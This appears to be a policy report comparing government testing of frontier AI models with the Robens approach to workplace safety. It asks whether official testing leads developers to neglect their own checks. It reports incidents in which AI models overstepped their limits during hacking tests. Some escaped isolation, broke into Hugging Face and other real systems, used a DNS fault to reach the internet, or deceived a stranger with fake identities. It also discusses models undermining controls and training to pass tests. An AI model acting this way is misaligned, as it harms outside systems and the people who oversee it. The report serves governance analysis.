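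CAISI is small and in some disarray. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the most senior officials to that office. Some people hope closer ties to the White House will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings. If the reports stay secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened.

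### A voluntary framework that may work as a licence

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

1. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency helps to set the threshold and then decides which models exceed it.
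3. Developers who take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The Federation objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres to assess the models, because the centres don't depend on the developers for money.

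The order does not formally create a licensing system. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or permit. Just Security, a legal journal, adds that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute.

But on 12 June the Commerce Department used another statute, on export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The department apparently acted because Amazon had reported a way round the models' safeguards. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted,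 according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had similarly called the framework "voluntary" in name only. They are largely right about the government's power, because a company that has just seen a rival lose two products has good reason to treat a request as a requirement.

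The comparison with licensing is weaker on procedure. A nuclear operator can read the conditions of its licence. The administration finished the AI framework in August but still had not released it in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner was still asking in October which models it covered. According to the Federation, the developer hands over the model and officials measure it. The developer doesn't have to argue that the model is safe, so this arrangement can restrict a release without making the company do the thinking that a safety case requires.

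Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, even if their developers wanted to provide it.

### The European Commission as inspector

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and require access to a model, including its source code. It can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

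These powers resemble a British inspector's improvement and prohibition notices but carry much larger penalties. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. However, companies do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

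The Commission's powers may also not cover the development stage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, the company's models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A government test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent this. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Commission may soon test that argument. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

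| Body or arrangement | What it examines | When, and with what access | Can it stop a release? | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Often before release, with the access a company agrees to give | No | Adviser |
| CAISSI | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Often before release, with the access a company agrees to give | No | Adviser |
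| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not formally, but the government has used export controls to withdraw models | Adviser on paper, licensing authority in practice |
| European Commission | Systemic risks and compliance with the AI Act | Mainly after release, with legal power to demand access | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but release needs no approval | Inspector |

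### The developer's own duties

The AI Act's central duty is goal-setting. A company must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its model, but can largely choose how. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. Under its safety and security chapter, a company decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, evaluates the model, goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable, and sends the Commission a report explaining its reasoning.

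Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show that it complies by other adequate means. Approved codes under Britain's 1974 Act work in almost the same way. The main difference is that a British court decides whether a precaution was reasonably practicable, whereas the Code lets each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge weak criteria, but after four months of enforcement nobody knows how strict it will be.

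California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents. Because each developer writes its own plan, a company can meet the planning requirement by writing a weak plan and following it.

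Each promise a developer makes in its plan is another way it can break the law, so it has a reason to be vague. California has no power to reject a plan, as HSE does offshore. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use developers' safety plans to hold them to account. OpenAI has now written a plan for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the Californian law and the European Code. OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. That is encouraging if OpenAI keeps up those practices, but it is probably freer to drop them than the ones in its legal plan.

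New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a goal-setting duty much like those in the 1974 Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

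Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so it is the clearest licensing proposal.
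- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act relates most directly to Neil Kinnock's complaint about British factories, because it would make developers pay for harm that other people now bear. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

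### What a government test says about responsibility

Factory inspectors in 1970 did not warn employers about the limits of their inspections, but the British government tried from the start to prevent misunderstanding of its AI tests. Its 2023 paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* stated that the Institute's evaluations would not designate any system as safe and that the Institute would not be responsible for release decisions.

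Developers mention these tests when they release a model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the British and American institutes tested it for catastrophic risks. Anthropic decided to release the model based on its own assessment under its own policy, and it did not present the government tests as approval. But a customer who reads that two governments have tested a model could take that as approval, particularly if neither government has published its findings.

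Some tests also give companies free technical help. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI was not fined over either set of findings.

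In the United States, official statements put responsibility on AI companies. According to ABC News, Trump asked them in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and for stronger public bodies to evaluate models before release, whereas British employers in 1970 mostly asked for fewer detailed rules. But a single national system might also suit OpenAI better than separate laws in every state.

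### Safety cases without a regulator to refuse them

Researchers began to propose safety cases for AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from doing so, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The British institute took up the idea of safety cases the same year. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it no longer applies once models become capable enough to do serious damage.

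OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its models broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing" any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

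OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends the approach from training to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The model and its safeguards must pass one review before staff can use the model in ordinary work, and another before the public can use it. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back the release. An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

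An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows the kind of claim such a case has to support, in this instance that a model in training could not reach the internet. One agent found a fault in the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It has also built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

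These are specific claims that an outsider could check. But OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether to accept it, and no outside regulator can refuse it. OpenAI has at least shown that it will stop training at its own expense, but it did so only after something had gone wrong.

### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have started to let outside organisations work alongside their staff. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*.

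A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.

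*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the terms Apollo agreed to. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

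These terms are better than silence, but they leave OpenAI much control over what the public can verify. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Embedded assessors can see far more than a visiting factory inspector could, but they cannot order a company to change anything.

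More companies will soon have some kind of outside checker. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). IAPP, a trade association news site, described the accord's commitments as "morally binding" in a headline (Duball). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies later accepted. Each must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each must also have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January, and should aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

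Much of this resembles what the Robens Committee wanted firms to do for themselves. But no statutory duty or inspector backs the accord, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

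## Does the Robens diagnosis hold for government AI testing?

Government testers, auditors and embedded assessors now all check parts of what frontier developers do, so a developer could leave the search for its own faults to them. For products used at work, British law already assigns responsibility for that search.

### The 1974 Act applied to AI

In 2018 Lord Stevenson asked the government whether section 6 of the 1974 Act, which makes suppliers test what they sell for use at work, covered AI. His question, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, mentioned software that controls machinery, designs equipment or supports decisions affecting people's safety. The government answered that section 6 applied, and that it was up to the supplier "to develop tests that are sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe".

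Carnegie UK (2022), a foundation that had worked with Stevenson on the question, complained to a parliamentary committee that this fact had "languished in obscurity" while people speculated about new AI laws. Carnegie UK (2023) added the economic argument that section 6 makes whoever creates a risk pay for testing it. But the foundation also wanted an independent international institute to test AI, and enough money for HSE to enforce section 6. It evidently thought official testing would support the supplier's duty rather than weaken it.

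HSE says it regulates AI that affects safety in the workplaces it covers. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that the regulator treats AI as an ordinary risk under the 1974 Act. Australia's safety laws also drew on Robens. Allens' *Applying WHS principles to the regulation of AI in the workplace* (2025) reports that an Australian Senate committee recommended in November 2024 that the government extend those laws to workplace risks from AI.

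However, these laws cover little of what government testers examine. Section 6 is about whether equipment used at work could hurt people, so a model that helps a criminal break into a bank's computers probably falls outside it.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, made an early case for goal-setting law for frontier developers themselves. They argued that the law should begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level. They expected detailed rules to go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, because the risks were poorly understood, most safety practices were new and the developers knew more than any regulator. But they also assumed that developers' interests differ from the public's, and they wanted regulators and independent outsiders to supervise the companies closely from the start, perhaps with officials permanently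 in their offices.

Schuett and colleagues' complaint about box-ticking is very close to Robens's, but their remedy is different. Robens wanted fewer rules and fewer routine inspections, while Schuett and colleagues want a lot of supervision now and probably more rules later, as regulators learn what works. On the separate question of whether official tests would make developers careless, the comparisons between AI companies and factories are this report's inferences from the British evidence, not claims by Schuett and colleagues.

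### What carries over from the factories

Detailed tests go out of date even faster in AI than detailed rules did in factories. The AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's government tester, measures hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. No model had completed the harder of its two ranges until May 2026, when a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had come out only a month earlier, completed it in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). If a hacking test took as long to become law as British safety regulations once did, it would be out of date by the time it came into force.

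But AISI doesn't need Parliament's permission to build a harder range, and by July it was trying out a new one. Fast change is a good reason to keep particular tests out of legislation, but a weak reason to stop official testing.

Developers also know their own models best. To measure a dangerous ability, a tester has to get the model to show it, which takes the right instructions, tools and extra training. Schuett and colleagues point out that the best methods differ between models and that the developer's staff know which ones work. A government tester with a month's access may miss an ability that the company could have found. But this knowledge doesn't make a company search harder for dangerous abilities. Government testers can also compare rival companies' models on the same task, and security agencies know things about sophisticated attackers that many companies don't.

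People may also mistakenly treat a clean test result as clearance. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a serious fault, and a government test would find it a quarter of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still about 16 per cent. A manager who drops a good internal check because of that result has probably made the model more dangerous. The cladding contractor at Grenfell seems to have made this kind of mistake about building control, but nobody has yet shown that an AI developer has done so.

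A fixed list of tests also encourages companies to work on passing the tests instead of reducing the risk. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that reduced emissions during official tests. An AI developer could get a similar result without cheating, by training a model on tasks that resemble the test until the score looks safe.

### Where AI is different

The Committee's practical objection to close supervision mostly doesn't apply to frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas factory inspectors had about 400,000 premises to cover. In 1971 the nuclear inspectorate had about 2.4 inspectors for each licensed site. At that ratio, six developers would need about 15 inspectors. The real number would be larger, because each developer builds many models that are hard to examine, but governments could easily afford it.

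The problem Robens diagnosed would return if governments tried to supervise everyone who uses the models. Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a government can either ask the frontier companies once to make their models resist misuse, or ask thousands of other businesses that lack the expertise to do anything about it.

Displacement is also more plausible for closely supervised AI developers than it was for factory managers, who hardly ever met an inspector. A developer that sends its models to AISI before release and gets back a list of weaknesses has much more reason to rely on the tester. The American meat plants, where an inspector was often present every day, are a closer comparison than the British factories.

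AI companies have not had time to become apathetic in the way the Committee described. Californian and European authorities have been able to enforce their rules for less than a year, so a mass of old rules cannot be the reason if a developer neglects a risk today.

The heads of these companies also talk about the danger often, so it is hard to call them apathetic. Ritchie quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. But the Committee's explanation of apathy began with the rarity of accidents, and that part fits AI better, because an engineer can work on AI for years without seeing a disaster.

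Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example of ordinary inattention. Automated monitors had flagged some training tasks as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company was also producing new tasks faster than it could check them, so haste may explain the mistakes better than indifference.

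Most of the people a frontier model might harm have no connection with its developer. Carnegie UK bases its case for regulation on costs that fall on workers, customers and third parties instead of on the company. The Robens Committee could hope that workers would press their employer about hazards they saw every day, but the future victims of a cyberattack cannot press an AI developer in the same way. Self-regulation is therefore less promising for AI than it was for factories, and Neil Kinnock's explanation that employers neglected safety because neglect was cheap is more relevant.

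The Committee itself wanted direct state control of plants where one accident could kill many people. A model that could help someone carry out a biological attack is more like those plants than like a workshop, so anyone who quotes Robens against official control of such models is leaving out part of his argument.

### Who was responsible for the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had taken unauthorised action against real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. These incidents help check the theory because in some cases one organisation built the test and another ran it.

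Anthropic found four cases, the earliest from January, in which the model broke into real organisations' systems during a test. Each time, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. An outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests, which Anthropic ran as part of its regular pre-release checks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which noticed the open connection until July.

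This looks a little like displacement. Since April Anthropic had been strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to this and related work. In August it admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It had relied largely on one protection, the setup of the test environment, and had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. A company that strengthens its own systems but overlooks an outsider's may be assuming that the outsider has secured them.

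A simpler explanation is that nobody saw the danger. Anthropic says that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk. Staff who thought so could have overlooked the risk without assuming that Irregular was handling it. Anthropic's accounts do not describe what its staff assumed about Irregular's checks, so the evidence for displacement is only suggestive. METR agreed to investigate, with access to employees as well as records, and may be able to find out what staff assumed.

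Irregular is a private partner, and government testers had no part in these four tests. So even if Anthropic did rely on Irregular, the incidents are not evidence that official testing makes developers careless.

AISI had an incident in a test it set up and ran itself. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, a model used fake identities to try to deceive a stranger. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters, as was standard in such tests, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It admits it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It found no resulting real-world harm.

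Here the tester, AISI, may have relied on the developers. It had not told the models to leave real people alone because, it explains, such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models that had been through safety training. New Zealand's mining officials also trusted a company's competence too much before Pike River, but they were far slower to act. AISI's security team noticed the unusual traffic, stopped every run within an hour of the alert and published an account a week later.

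OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test by exploiting a flaw nobody had known about. There is no sign that OpenAI was relying on an outsider.

| Test | Who set it up | Main failure | Sign of reliance on someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four cases | Irregular built the tests and Anthropic ran them | Internet access left open by mistake | Some, on a private partner |
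| AISI's exercise | AISI | Internet access allowed without suitable monitoring | Some, on the developers' safety training |
| OpenAI's internal test | OpenAI | Models got through the isolation | None apparent |

Publicity seems to have done more than any inspector to make Anthropic look for its own failures. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began a review of about 141,000 test runs. That review missed one case, and the company eventually searched some 481 million records. The first two victims it reached had not noticed anything. This resembles Johnson's finding that American firms improved after officials publicised another firm's fine, except that OpenAI published the news itself and was not fined. One case proves little, but it suggests that disclosure by one developer can make another look harder for its own failures.

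### The four claims under three kinds of testing

The Committee's argument combined four claims, which fare differently when applied to AI. They also depend on whether the government advises, inspects or licenses.

| Claim | Advisory testing | Binding inspection | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of responsibility | Plausible, because help is free and faults carry no penalty | Less likely if penalties are large | Depends on who has to show that the model is safe |
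| The legal minimum becomes the target | Weak, though a well-known test could become an unofficial minimum | Likely | Likely, especially once developers learn what gets approval |
| Rules address the wrong causes | Strong, but testers can change their tests quickly | Strong if the law leaves out research and development | Strong if permission covers only public release |
| Inspectors are too few | Lack of power matters more | Expertise is probably the main shortage | Serious, because a shortage causes delay |

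Government testing is most likely to displace developers' own testing when it is advisory. Ritchie says that companies get "a useful free service" from AISI. If AISI is likely to find a weakness before release, a developer loses little by leaving the search to it. The European Commission could give developers a stronger reason to search for themselves, because its fines can cost far more than a thorough search.

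Licensing could either discourage or encourage developers' own safety work. Under the American framework, a developer may wait to hear what officials find, but a North Sea operator cannot proceed without producing its own safety case. An AI licence with the same requirement would probably displace less of developers' own safety work than free advice does.

A legal minimum is a more serious problem once the law has real force, because a test could then become a target. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the worst one, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic (2026) warns that nobody can be sure how far such results apply to the real world. If a regulator required a score below 5 per cent on that simulation, developers could train their models to achieve it without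 making them much less reckless elsewhere.

Robens's claim that inspectors focused on the wrong causes of accidents is the one that applies best to AI testing. In September Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Its checks before release had not shown how severe the problem was, because none of them included a badly configured exercise with no legitimate solution. AISI also concluded that models can cause harm in research settings, as well as when people misuse public ones. A government that tests only finished models would miss the harm in research settings, much as factory inspectors checked the guards on machines while most accidents had other causes.

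The Committee's remedy, letting inspectors look at how a firm organised safety, makes sense for AI too. Inspectors would need to examine how a company trains its models, isolates them during tests and lets its own staff use them. The European law's possible exemption for research could be a serious gap.

A shortage of inspectors matters least under the present British system because, as Ritchie points out, AISI could not make a company co-operate or fix anything even with twice the staff. A shortage would matter a great deal under licensing, as the long delays at England's Building Safety Regulator suggest. Companies would press an understaffed AI regulator to approve models quickly, because a delay of several months could leave a new model out of date before it went on sale.

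### Designs that would keep developers looking

Governments could reduce displacement by making developers test first and commit themselves to the results. The procedure might run like this:

1. The developer tests its model and gives the government the results, with a list of the risks it did not examine.
2. Government testers repeat some of this work and add tests that the developer has not seen.
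3. If they find a serious fault that a competent search would have revealed, the developer pays a penalty, even if it fixes the fault immediately.
4. The government publishes what it tested and what the developer missed, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The 1974 Act limits reliance on someone else's tests, and that limit would be a useful standard for the third step. A developer could use AISI's results, but it could not blame AISI for a risk that AISI had never examined. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also argues for wider duties of care on frontier developers, and says good documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. A company that could show it had searched thoroughly would have a defence if it still missed something.

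The penalty would have to be large. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault. The developer's ordinary tests would find 40 per cent of such faults, while a thorough search would find 90 per cent and cost an extra $5 million. Government testers would catch half of the rest. The thorough search would then reduce the chance of a penalty from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. The penalty would have to be at least $100 million for that reduction alone to cover the cost of the search.

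The maximum penalty under California's law, $1 million, would give the developer only a $50,000 incentive to search. The highest European fine would give a company with a turnover of €50 billion a €75 million incentive. Companies have other reasons to search, such as protecting their reputation, but a small fine would add almost nothing to those reasons.

Large penalties would stop companies from volunteering for tests. Ritchie thinks this could happen even now, because a company that failed to act on a warning from AISI might face a negligence claim. Penalties would therefore work only if testing were compulsory. The law should also spare developers that find and report their own faults, or they would have a reason not to look.

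People also disagree about who should impose the penalties. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Ritchie wants a regulator, but would keep it separate from AISI and strictly limit what the two share. The Robens Committee rejected a similar separation.

Separating AISI from the regulator would protect AISI's relations with the companies, but it could also make the penalties ineffective. If AISI could not tell the regulator which faults it had found, a developer could still leave the search to AISI without risking a penalty. One solution would be to require the developer to report any serious fault to the regulator, whoever found it.

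Existing incident-reporting laws offer a partial model. METR notes that New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that the similar European duty depends on how the law defines a serious incident. A fault that testers find before it does harm might not count, so a new law would have to include such faults explicitly.

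The tests also need someone clearly in charge of keeping the model contained. Anthropic has said it will approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That would be a sensible legal rule for any test a developer runs, whoever built the test. When a government body runs the test, that body should be responsible.

Fairly prescriptive rules may be better here than broad duties. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to tell the model what it must not touch, and to monitor it continuously. AISI now requires its staff to justify any internet access. These precautions are specific and easy to check, like a guard on a machine. Accidents fell steeply after the detailed rules for power presses were introduced. Schuett and colleagues accept that governments can already write some requirements for AI as specific rules.

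### How to tell whether displacement is happening

Researchers could look for displacement by comparing how well developers test for risks that the government also tests and for risks that it doesn't. The American framework, for example, covers hacking ability but not a model's ability to manipulate people. Suppose a developer's own tests used to find 80% of all the serious faults discovered before release, for both hacking and manipulation. If that share later fell to 50% for hacking but stayed at 80% for manipulation, the developer might be leaving hacking tests to the government.

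The government might instead have become better at finding faults that the developer could never have found. To rule this out, researchers should count only faults that the developer's earlier methods would have revealed. Working hours would be a poor measure of effort, because AI now does much of the checking. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to review 9.2 million records when searching for further incidents.

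A government could also run an experiment. For each new model, it could choose one kind of risk at random for extra testing, announce the choice in advance, and see whether the developer did less of its own work on that risk. Every risk would still get the usual tests. Six developers each releasing four models a year, with four kinds of risk per model, would provide 96 combinations a year. A large effect might be visible within a year or two, but a small one probably would not, because results from the same company would tend to be similar.

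The most direct evidence of displacement would come from inside the companies, such as staff writing that they could skip a test because AISI was going to do it. The Grenfell inquiry discovered a similar assumption only after the fire, but METR's staff at Anthropic could ask about it now. They might equally find that engineers test more thoroughly before a government test because they don't want officials to find something they missed.
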